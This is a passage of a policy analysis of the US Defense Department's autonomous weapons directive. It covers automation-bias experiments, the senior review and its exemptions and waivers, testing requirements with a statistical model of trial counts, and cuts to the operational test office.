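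A supervisor with only seconds to act can still exercise judgment if the situation is simple and training has covered the ways the weapon can go wrong. Otherwise the important judgments are made earlier, by the people who choose the mode, approve the criteria and write the rules of engagement. The directive allows this, and it can work well. For example, a ship's captain who switches the Phalanx to automatic with no friendly aircraft nearby has made a sound decision that will need little correction. In Iraq the earlier decisions were poor, and the people at the consoles would have struggled to correct them.

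Hawley's history of the automatic mode also supports the American view that the right level of human judgment depends on the setting. Engineers adapted the mode's control logic from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where heavy automation was reasonable. The Patriot worked in lower, more crowded airspace, where mistaken identity was much more likely. The Army's first guidance told crews not to use automatic mode, but the Army came to rely on it after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, despite Hawley's warnings.

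### Experiments on automation bias

Accident reports cannot establish how often people defer to a machine, because investigators mostly study the cases that went wrong. Experiments can measure this more directly. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

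Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, co-wrote *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). The study tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide from features such as wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds with the features partly or fully hidden and only 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

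In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was correct, and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The estimated rate was 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Participants who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

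The pattern suggests that a little knowledge of AI can make people overconfident in it, which would be a reason to avoid very brief training. But the researchers did not assign people different amounts of AI knowledge, so something else about these groups could explain the result. Switching answers is also an imperfect measure of bias, because a participant who drops a wrong answer after good advice has used the AI well.

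*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who did the same task in 2025, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time the analysis separated good advice from bad, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves.

| Result in the easier rounds | Cadets | Civilians |
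|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The estimates in the last row adjust for differences such as age, AI background and skill at the task. The cadets also paid more attention to evidence of reliability. They switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but this description made almost no difference to the civilians.

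The figures of about 45% probably overstate distrust of AI. Kahn and colleagues say the analysis covers advice that contradicted a participant's first answer. But the totals, 1,592 civilian trials and 516 cadet trials, are close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a participant's correct answer and there was no reason to switch. The finding that cadets followed bad advice less often is more reliable.

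More human involvement can make the outcome worse if operators reject a system's correct output. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

The cadet study offers some support for the directive's reliance on training, but it cannot show that training caused the difference, partly because the civilians answered three years earlier, before ChatGPT made AI advice familiar. The cadets were also volunteers taking an online survey, not experienced operators in combat.

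The task also resembles approving a semi-autonomous weapon's suggestions more than supervising an autonomous weapon. Participants who did nothing kept their own answer, whereas a Patriot in automatic mode fires if its crew does nothing. The mistake a supervisor most needs to avoid is failing to step in when the machine gives no warning, and the study did not test whether people make it.

Better weapons may not solve this problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. They add that an organization may be at fault if its procedures call for personnel to trust a system more than it deserves. The Patriot crews had learned to trust their system too much, so certifying that operators have completed their training is useful only if the training teaches them when to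 doubt the weapon.

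## The senior review before development and before fielding

Some autonomous weapons need a senior review in addition to the tests, legal checks and purchasing decisions that apply to other US weapons.

### Who approves

The military service or agency that wants the weapon applies to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy. Under the 2023 directive, applications go to the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. The 2012 version named no such office, and according to Scharre, it was not clear then how to start a review, or even where to ask whether a weapon needed one.

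The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US military officer, take part in both reviews. The third approver is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. All three must approve the weapon unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives the review.

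Under the 2012 directive, the same three officials handled both stages. One of them was the under secretary for acquisition, whose job the department split between two under secretaries in 2018. The 2023 version made each successor responsible for one stage. It also gave the role of the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs in the decision to the Vice Chairman. Neither version gives anyone outside the Pentagon a role in the decision or sets a deadline for it.

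### When the two reviews take place

The first senior review must come before formal development begins. The Pentagon's largest programs begin formal development at Milestone B, the decision to move from maturing a technology to engineering a weapon for production. Other programs begin it after the preliminary design review at the end of the technology phase.

Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use or using it in operations. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count. The definition applies to every acquisition route, so a prototype that troops use in real operations counts as fielded. The 2012 version of the directive defined neither "development" nor "fielding", so people could disagree about when a program had to apply for review.

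Laboratory research, prototyping and early experiments happen before the first review. Horowitz calls the belief that the directive limits this work one of three myths holding back the Pentagon's use of autonomy. In early 2023 even the most advanced projects were still experiments, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*. Its examples were the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are drones designed to fly with crewed fighters, and the Navy's Sea Hunter and Overlord uncrewed ships.

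One practical reason to leave research out of the review is that officials have to judge a design, a plan for using it and a plan for testing it, and a laboratory project may have none of these. Another is that experiments produce evidence that officials need for a later review. But by the time senior officials examine a weapon, a service may have spent years on it, which makes it harder to reject.

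The senior review does not cover research and prototyping, but the directive as a whole applies to the design and testing of autonomous weapons. It also requires the services to support only weapons that are lawful, technically feasible and consistent with its standards. Horowitz's claim that nothing in the directive regulates research and prototyping is therefore slightly too strong.

The timing is less clear when a company develops a weapon at its own expense and sells the Pentagon a finished product. The directive requires both reviews if the department will develop the weapon and then field it. This suggests that a finished product needs only the second review, in which case officials would not examine the design until the company had built the weapon.

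### What the officials verify

The officials verify seven matters before development and seven before fielding. Five appear on both lists, first as a design or plan and later as something the program must have carried out or shown.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate human judgment in the way commanders expect to plan and use the weapon | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its interface, doctrine and training allow such judgment, as well as careful and lawful use |
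| Failures and interference | The design minimizes the probability and consequences of failures, through measures such as safety features, tamper protection and cybersecurity | These protections are in place, along with monitoring for changes in environment, data or use that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist to test the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon under those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior |
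| AI, if the weapon uses it | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's AI principles and Responsible AI strategy | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |
| Limits on an engagement | The weapon's design keeps it within the intended time, area and other limits, or makes it stop or ask an operator | No separate item |
| Risks to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for them | No separate item |
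| Training and doctrine | No separate item | Both are adequate, under periodic review and in use |
| Interface | No separate item | Trained operators can readily understand it, see the weapon's status and switch functions on and off |

A program can pass the first review largely on documents, but the second requires working equipment, trained people and test results. For example, before development, a program office might present a drone design that includes a command to abort an attack, along with a plan to test the command under jamming. Before fielding, the office would have to present the results of those tests and evidence that crews can use the command properly.

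The 2012 version of the directive listed five matters for senior officials to review before development and six before fielding. The 2023 version added risks to non-targets to the development list and an item on AI to both lists. Scharre thought the clause on non-targets was important because much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they will attack something other than the intended target. But the fielding list omits that clause, so officials at that stage would have to look for the risk in the test results and the legal review. The fielding list also omits the limits on time and area, although the directive's general rules on testing still cover them.

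Neither list sets a numerical limit, such as a maximum rate of mistaken attacks. The planned testing must meet a standard that fits the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, so a weapon used near civilians should need stronger evidence than one that hunts submarines far out at sea. The directive defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, so officials can approve a weapon they expect to make some mistakes.

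Horowitz expects some weapons to meet the criteria much more easily than others. Showing that an algorithm accurately recognizes enemy ships or aircraft would be easier than showing that it can attack the right individual people. Showing that it can judge whether a person is a combatant would be harder still. An autonomous tank would also have trouble meeting the criteria, because it could encounter so many different situations and targets. The criteria could keep such weapons out of service for years even though the directive doesn't ban them.

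### The four exemptions

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to work autonomously
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that protect bases, ships, aircraft or vehicles with people in them, if they attack only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) and respond to attacks that are very fast or arrive in overwhelming numbers
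- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that attack only materiel to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some forms of electronic attack

Weapons exempt from the senior review must still meet the directive's requirements for human judgment, testing and legal review, and go through the ordinary acquisition process. Horowitz argues that existing checks are enough for defensive and non-lethal systems. The Navy's Phalanx gun, for example, is exempt because it is purely defensive.

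The Congressional Research Service's March 2026 primer is imprecise in referring to a senior review for certain semi-autonomous systems as well as autonomous ones. Some semi-autonomous systems could require the review under the directive's 2012 version because of its rule on lost communications, but under the 2023 version a weapon that is only semi-autonomous does not need it.

The 2012 version had only three exemptions and did not include the one for defending uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that much depends on the word "defending" in the new exemption. An enemy might attack almost any drone in its territory, so a program office could describe almost any weapon on the drone as defensive. Kallenborn gives the example of a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon. If it wandered near enemy tanks,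 it could fight them without senior approval, even though tanks usually have people inside, as long as it did not target people.

The text supports part of this objection. The exemption for crewed vehicles is limited to local defense against fast or massed attacks, and Scharre noticed that the exemption for uncrewed vehicles doesn't include that wording. But the robot dog would still need an operator who could stop it before it did unacceptable damage. A program office that armed a drone to search for tanks would also struggle to argue that the weapon was there to defend the drone.

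The 2023 version extended the exemption for crewed sites to networked defenses, whose weapons can be away from the base or ship they protect. Scharre pointed out that under the old rule, people near the weapon could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Breaking Defense concluded that under the new rule, the weapon may still fire if the network fails and no supervisor is on site.

That conclusion is doubtful. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can stop an engagement even when the weapon system fails, and it lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. A weapon that kept choosing targets after losing contact with its only supervisor would not seem to meet that definition, so it would not qualify for the exemption.

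### Who decides whether a weapon is exempt

Officials who find that a weapon is exempt from the review must document that finding, a requirement Scharre compared to adding a box to check. Previously, a weapon could move through the acquisition system without anyone having to consider whether it needed the review.

The directive does not specify which official makes this finding. Human Rights Watch, citing Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, called for more clarity about who is responsible. The service or agency developing the weapon probably makes the first judgment, because it has to submit any weapon that needs approval.

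It can ask for advice from the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group. The members represent the three under secretaries, the General Counsel, the Chief Digital and AI Officer, the director of operational testing and several parts of the Joint Staff. All must be federal employees or serving members of the military. The group advises on whether a weapon needs the review and helps programs deal with likely problems in advance.

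The working group also supports the senior officials but has no vote. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that it would "put the paper package together" while those officials made the decision. How it assembles the evidence could still affect the outcome. Kallenborn thought its usefulness would depend heavily on who sat on it, because the questions are technical and vary widely between weapons.

The group advises programs on exemptions only if they ask. If a program office wrongly believes its weapon is exempt and does not ask, the directive gives the group no power to require a review. The main safeguard is then the written record, which at least lets someone check the reasoning later.

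### An armed drone in the flow chart

The directive's flow chart reduces these rules to four questions:

- Does an earlier approval cover the weapon, or is it intended only for semi-autonomous use?
- Is it an operator-supervised defense of crewed platforms or installations, aimed at materiel, against fast or massed attacks?
- Is it an operator-supervised defense of uncrewed vehicles or vessels, aimed at materiel?
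- Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel?

If the answer to any of these is yes, the program follows the ordinary acquisition process. Otherwise it needs the senior review.

A hypothetical new armed drone has software that recognizes one model of enemy missile launcher. An operator gives it a search area of 100 square kilometers and a time limit of two hours, and it attacks any launcher of that model it finds. The drone is autonomous because the operator has chosen only a type of target.

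The answer to all four questions is no, so the drone needs the review. It is new and autonomous, it attacks instead of defending something, and it carries explosives. Giving an operator a video feed and a stop button would make it operator-supervised, but it would still need the review, because supervision counts toward an exemption only for defensive weapons.

Before formal development, the program office would have to explain how the drone stays within its area and time limit, how it avoids civilian trucks that resemble launchers, and how engineers will test it against decoys. Before fielding, the office would need the test results, a completed legal review, and evidence that crews understand when the software is likely to go wrong. If the officials refuse at either stage, the office must not develop or field the drone, according to the flow chart.

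Suppose the department limits the same drone to targets that an operator has chosen. The drone marks possible launchers on a screen, the operator picks one, and the drone flies to it and attacks. This version is semi-autonomous, so the answer to the first question is yes and it does not need a senior review. Officials record the exemption, and the drone still goes through testing and a legal review.

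The two versions could share all their hardware and most of their software. But the second would lose the exemption if it kept a mode for hunting launchers by itself, even as a fallback, or if a later software update added one.

### Changes to an approved weapon

An approved weapon needs new reviews at both stages if substantial changes take it outside what officials approved. If officials had approved the hunting drone to attack missile launchers in open desert, a version for attacking supply trucks in a city would almost certainly need new approval.

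Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that an older weapon that gains autonomous functions may need its first review even if the military has used the original for years. Horowitz's discussion of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft illustrates this. In the current plan, a human pilot flying with the drones oversees their use of force. A second generation might attack enemy bombers under mission orders without a pilot choosing each target, and that change would normally require the review.

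Human Rights Watch thought the new rule might answer an old criticism about armed drones. The military had first used some of these drones unarmed, for surveillance, and critics said they escaped proper review when the military later armed them.

The directive requires a new review only for substantial changes, which gives officials some discretion. Before the Defense Department reissued the directive in 2023, Gregory Allen of CSIS had warned that requiring a new review for every software update or retrained AI model could make an already difficult approval process impossible to complete. Allen suggested that officials approve the process for retraining and testing a model, and specify in advance which new features would require another review. The 2023 version does not adopt this system, but officials could do something similar by approving a weapon and its update process together.

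### The waiver for urgent military need

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any of the three under secretaries or the Vice Chairman may request a waiver. The 2012 version listed the three approvers with "and", implying that they had to request it together. The 2023 version uses "or", which Scharre takes to mean that they no longer all need to agree, so an official who wanted a weapon could seek a waiver even if a colleague objected.

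Scharre describes the waiver as effectively an escape clause from the entire approval process. Human Rights Watch wants the department to limit the waiver's use and objects that it could apply even to autonomous weapons that target people. The directive does not define urgent need, set an expiry date for waivers or require a review once the emergency is over.

The waiver covers only the senior review and the criteria in the table, so the directive's separate rules on human judgment, testing and legal review still apply. Its main effect is that the three officials no longer have to confirm that a program has followed those rules before troops receive the weapon. Congress now requires the department to notify it of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

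### The public record of reviews

In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Human Rights Watch quotes a Congressional Research Service report from the same year, which stated that no weapon was known to have gone through the review, because the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons.

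According to Breaking Defense, the spokesperson's statement could mean either that no program had the combination of features that triggers the review, or that any such program had received a waiver. The first seems more likely, since the most advanced projects were still experiments four years later.

The Pentagon has since stopped saying whether any weapon has gone through the review. On January 30, 2023, civil society groups asked an official whether any had done so under the 2012 version. He said he could not comment on individual systems, though the department was "constantly having conversations" about how weapons fell under the directive. Horowitz gave a similar answer that summer. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that a spokesperson again declined to discuss particular weapons in September, and that officials gave no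 explicit reason for the silence.

In the most informative remark, from August 2023, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy and AI told DefenseScoop that the department had "started that process" under the new version, but indicated that classification limited what the expert could discuss. "Started that process" may mean that a weapon was under review, or only that the working group had begun its work.

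The Replicator program made the question more pressing. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks launched it in 2023 to field thousands of relatively cheap autonomous systems within two years, in response to China's military buildup. She said these systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, which left open whether some of them would need the review.

In February 2024 Aditi Kumar of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office with a leading role in Replicator, said her team was developing systems while refining plans for their use. She said that if the directive applied to one of them, the team would work with the policy office to bring it into the review and speed up the process. DefenseScoop's *DIU consults Pentagon policy shop to move Replicator technology at ‘responsible speed’* (2024) noted that officials had still not revealed any weapon subject to the review. The advocacy group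 Public Citizen reports that the Pentagon declined to answer a letter from 14 civil society organizations asking whether Replicator would involve autonomous lethal force.

Little has become public since then. A July 2026 article in Just Security noted that there were no reports of the US military authorizing offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but that the Pentagon had not directly said it wasn't deploying them. The article said Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually produce such a weapon.

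The Congressional Research Service's March 2026 primer no longer includes the statement that no reviews were known to have taken place. It says instead that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing or has developed lethal autonomous weapons. The change does not show that a review has taken place, because the Pentagon's refusal to comment would be reason enough to remove the earlier statement. Congress has required annual reports on approvals and deployments through 2029, so its defense committees may know more than the public.

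The Pentagon has a reasonable case for keeping particular weapons secret, because an enemy could benefit from learning what they can do autonomously. This is a weaker reason to withhold the total number of reviews, refusals and waivers. The 2019 statement gave the number of required reviews, zero, without exposing any program.

### Does the review hold weapons back?

In 2022 Allen described the review as a very high hurdle. A program had to provide considerable evidence that it met each of 11 requirements, and obtain the signatures of the country's highest-ranking officer and two under secretaries. Allen thought perhaps the strongest proof of the review's rigor was that no Pentagon organization had even tried to pass it. Kahn wrote that some of the department's leaders had in effect treated the review as a barrier, but attributed this to confusion about its scope and purpose.

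Horowitz describes the senior review as "a simple checklist" based on existing rules and denies that it places an undue burden on the services. He sees misunderstanding as the real barrier, because fear of bureaucratic constraints discourages people from pursuing autonomous weapons that the policy allows. He also argues that the review can help a weapon succeed, since troops may trust it more if senior leaders have examined it.

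Some arms control advocates agree that the process is usable and object to it for that reason. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that the directive is "not a policy of self-restraint". She said it facilitates the development of autonomous weapons as long as the Pentagon follows existing legal rules and ethical principles.

The absence of applications is weak evidence that the review was too demanding. Officials also would not have applied if no program was ready for formal development, if they believed the policy prohibited autonomous weapons, or if they did not know where to apply. There is evidence for all three explanations.

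Horowitz's account fits the directive's text better, but it makes the work sound easier than it is. Most items on the list, including realistic testing and the legal review, repeat requirements that weapons must meet anyway. But a program could still need long and expensive trials to show that crews can exercise appropriate judgment over a weapon that chooses its own targets. Horowitz oversaw the rewriting and was also trying to persuade the services that they could work with the directive.

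The 2023 version made the review easier to enter. It also added three criteria and tightened several others, which made the review somewhat harder to pass. The review's effect now depends mostly on how often officials reject a weapon, demand changes or grant waivers, and the Pentagon has not published those figures.

The review may also restrain programs that never enter it. A program manager can avoid it by leaving the choice of targets to an operator. Some probably will, because the review requires three approvals before development and three more before fielding, with no deadline for either decision. The Pentagon would then field fewer autonomous weapons because of the review, but this effect would not appear in any count of approvals and refusals.

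## Verification, validation and testing of weapons with autonomous functions

Section 3 of the directive requires testing for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including those that do not need the senior review. This applies however the Pentagon buys the weapon and whether or not the department's independent test office oversees it. Senior officials examine test results only for the weapons they review, so testing is one of the few safeguards for all the others.

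Semi-autonomous weapons need tests because they may not hit the target an operator selects. If an operator selects a missile launcher on a screen and the drone flies into a fuel truck parked beside it, that is still an unintended engagement. Without trials, the operator could not have known how likely this was.

### Tests before fielding

The Department of Defense requires verification and validation of hardware and software. Verification checks that a weapon meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. A drone might pass verification because it can recognize a launcher from two kilometers away, as specified, but fail validation because hills and trees usually block its view from that distance.

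The weapon must also undergo realistic developmental and operational tests. Developmental tests take place while engineers are still designing the weapon and can fix faults cheaply. Operational tests show whether troops can carry out a mission with it in conditions close to combat.

This work includes cyber testing, which testers must repeat as the weapon develops to verify that the weapon can survive attacks on its software and networks. Jamison (2026), in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*, reported that the department had issued a new manual on this testing.

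The directive also requires evidence that the weapon works against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures. To meet this standard, the people playing the enemy should be able to see which tactics work against the weapon and use them more often. If a test team put the same plywood decoys in the same field every day, it would mostly learn whether a drone recognizes those decoys.

Testers must also analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior". The directive does not define this, but engineers generally use "emergent" for undesigned behavior that arises from the interaction of many parts. For example, each drone in a swarm might follow a sensible rule to leave a target alone if a neighbor has claimed it, but two drones might then keep yielding to each other so that neither attacks. Testers cannot write a pass-or-fail test for behavior they have not thought of, so they need some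 open-ended trials and time to search the recordings for unexpected behavior.

Weapons that use AI have two further requirements. Tests must show that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", so it could pass despite a weakness those requirements don't cover, such as failing to recognize images in fog. The military services must also design AI weapons to be resilient in real-world settings and against spoofing, which partly addresses this problem.

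Tests must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the weapon's autonomy algorithms on new input data. For example, if an enemy starts hiding launchers under a new kind of netting, engineers may need to retrain a drone's algorithms on pictures of the netting. The directive does not specify how quickly they must be able to do this. Retraining also changes the algorithm, so each retrained version needs more testing.

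### Tests after changes

Testing continues after the weapon's first full round of operational trials. The department must collect data on the weapon's performance and test any further changes to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. The directive calls for automated tools, such as simulation, whenever feasible. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings. For example, a drone that worked well in open desert may need new tests before troops use it in a city, even if its software is the same.

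How much retesting a change requires depends on the weapon's operating states and its state transition matrix. An operating state is "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", which in simple cases means what the weapon is doing. A state transition matrix describes which states the weapon can move between. The table shows the matrix for the autonomous launcher-hunting drone from the flow-chart example, with its two-hour limit.

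| Current state | Can it switch to transit? | To search? | To attack? | To return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | – | Yes, on reaching the search area | No | Yes, if the operator recalls it |
| Search | No | – | Yes, on recognizing a launcher | Yes, after two hours or on recall |
| Attack | No | Yes, if it loses sight of the launcher | – | Yes, if the operator aborts |
| Return | No | No | No | – |

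Several of the drone's safety features are prohibitions. It cannot attack on the way to its search area or on the way home. Testers have to check that the drone never makes a forbidden change between modes, and that it makes permitted ones only under the right conditions.

Now suppose jamming of satellite navigation keeps sending the drones off course. Engineers add a fifth state, in which the drone finds its way by comparing camera images with a stored map. The new state needs its own tests, for example to measure how far the drone drifts over featureless desert. The matrix also grows from 12 possible changes between states to 20, so engineers must decide whether to allow each of the eight new ones.

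The most dangerous of these is the switch from camera navigation to attack. If the software allows it, the drone could attack with a wrong estimate of its own position and hit a launcher outside the area the commander set. Earlier tests of the geographic limit would not have caught this, because satellite navigation was working during them. Under the directive, a change to the matrix "may require" new operational trials of the whole weapon, and the test office decides whether it does.

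This system works best for software with a small number of distinct modes. The definition of an operating state is so broad that someone has to choose how finely to divide the weapon's behavior, and a weapons program that divides it coarsely will have fewer new states to test. Retraining an image recognizer can also change what a drone attacks without adding a state or altering the matrix. The general requirement to test changes still applies then, but the specific trigger for a new round of full trials may not.

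### What "sufficient confidence" would cost

The directive does not quantify the "sufficient confidence" that testing, training and doctrine must provide. A simple statistical model gives a rough idea of what different thresholds would require.

Suppose the drone attacks the wrong thing in a fraction p of its attacks. The chance that it makes no such mistake in n independent trials is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. If testers want confidence C that the true rate is below p, they need enough flawless trials to make this chance no larger than 1 − C. Solving for n gives:

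n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the number of trials is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or −2.996 / −0.01005, which is just over 298. Testers therefore need 299 trials without a failure. The table adds the time and money required, assuming that testers run three trials a day and each trial destroys a $50,000 drone.

| Failure rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Flawless trials needed | Time | Cost of drones |
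|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 10 days | $1.5 million |
| 1% | 299 | 100 days | $15 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2.7 years | $150 million |

Showing that the error rate is ten times lower requires about ten times as many trials. Allowing for failures also increases the number, and a test plan that tolerates one failure needs 473 trials to support the 1% claim. Even a 1% rate may be too high, because a force that launched 1,000 of these drones could expect up to ten attacks on the wrong target.

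The model is too demanding in one respect, because it leaves out everything testers know except whether each trial succeeded. They can learn more from each flight by measuring how close the drone came to a mistake, and by choosing the combinations of weather, terrain and countermeasures that reveal the most. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, recommends this kind of statistical planning to get the most information from scarce resources and to combine data from separate tests.

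In other respects the model is too lenient, because it holds only if combat resembles the trials. After 299 successes in clear desert air, testers can make a claim only about clear desert air. To get the same assurance for desert, forest and city, each with and without jamming, they would need 1,794 trials. An adaptive enemy could also sharply raise the failure rate without any change to the drone. If it learned that a heater on the roof makes an ordinary truck look like a launcher, it could put heaters on every truck in the area.

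If testers restarted the count of trials after each substantial software update, then at three trials a day, engineers could release a fully retested drone at most about three times a year. To reprogram weapons rapidly, the department will have to accept weaker evidence for some updates. The directive allows this by requiring only "appropriate" tests of changes, but it does not specify how much weaker the evidence can be.

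Officials could make this standard more precise. The directive requires the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee research priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. A single threshold would not suit every weapon, but a program could state before its trials begin what failure rate it intends to rule out and with what confidence. Without such a target, it can run as many tests as its budget allows and then describe the result as sufficient.

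### What simulation can add

The test office accepts that live trials of every combat scenario are "simply not feasible". Simulation can cover some of the scenarios that live trials leave out. Engineers can run a virtual drone through millions of attacks, including ones too dangerous or expensive to stage, and rerun them all after each software update. Simulation is particularly good at finding failures, because a single mistake on a simulated street shows engineers what to check on a real one.

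Simulation provides much weaker evidence that failures are rare. Suppose 1% of real attacks involve something the simulation leaves out, such as smoke that confuses the drone's camera. Then even a million flawless simulated attacks cannot rule out an overall failure rate of 1%, because the drone might fail whenever there is smoke. Simulation can therefore reduce the number of live trials but not replace them. For the same reason, DOT&E wants testers to validate simulations continuously by comparing their predictions with physical test results.

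The Pentagon has been slow to write such methods into its rules. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, made 13 recommendations on weapons testing. GAO wanted policies to require repeated rounds of testing and digital twins, which are virtual copies of a weapon updated with data from the real one. The department agreed fully with seven, agreed partly with five and rejected one. By August 2026 the department had not addressed any of them, according to a letter from two Democratic lawmakers published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

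### Who does the testing

The military services and defense agencies test their own weapons. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees standards for operational testing. It also approves test plans for the largest programs and any others it chooses to oversee, and judges whether the weapons under its oversight have met the standard.

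Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed tests. The director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. Independence from the services matters because a service that has spent years developing a weapon has reason to judge its test results generously.

The department has written several guidance documents for this work. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) is a manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems that draws part of its authority from the directive. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier stage of testing, and the Department of Defense (2025) finished a similar guidebook for autonomous systems in September 2025. But the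 department's developmental test office acknowledges on its web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components and that the tools for assessing them are still emerging.

### Cuts to the operational test office

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he cited an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He also ended the office's contractor support, at least temporarily, and said the changes would save more than $300 million a year. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained in their letter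 that the department had still not provided any analysis to justify the decision.

The size of the staff cut depends on which starting figure is used. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office had 126 authorized civilian posts, 106 of them filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the total at 94 people, including 82 civilians, at the time of the order. The rows of a table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026, so the office may have regained some of its losses.

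Congress approved a 2026 budget for the office that was nearly as large as its 2025 budget, although Warren and Norcross wrote that the reorganization had cut the budget by almost 80%. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) shows a steep fall in the request for 2027.

| Budget line | 2026, approved | 2027, requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | $151.5 million | $101.4 million | −33% |
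| Live fire testing (how weapons survive hits and damage targets) | $108.1 million | $11.0 million | −90% |
| Operational test activities and analyses | $76.5 million | None | −100% |
| Total | $336.1 million | $112.4 million | −67% |

The budget tables do not include a reason for the reduction. Congress may also refuse it. In the 2026 defense act, Congress required the department to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. The Arms Control Association noted that a Senate committee's draft for 2027 would add to those duties by making DOT&E responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adaptive adversaries.

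The loss of staff has already affected oversight. Officers who assess individual programs told GAO that they had been assigned more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They lost access to centralized test data for about two months when contractor support stopped. Breaking Defense reported gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, which is especially worrying for autonomous weapons because jamming and spoofing are among the most likely ways to make them fail. GAO found that the reorganization streamlined some of the office's processes but reduced its capacity to oversee the 173 programs on its list.

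That list had contained 265 programs in 2024. Staff shortages do not explain the whole decline, since some programs were removed because they were canceled or merged. The larger gap in oversight may be in weapons that were never on the list. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that although the office had received $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more "middle tier" projects, the list included only 15 of roughly 110 in February 2026. The middle tier is a faster route for buying weapons, and DOT&E staff told GAO they were concerned that the services could use it to avoid some operational tests.

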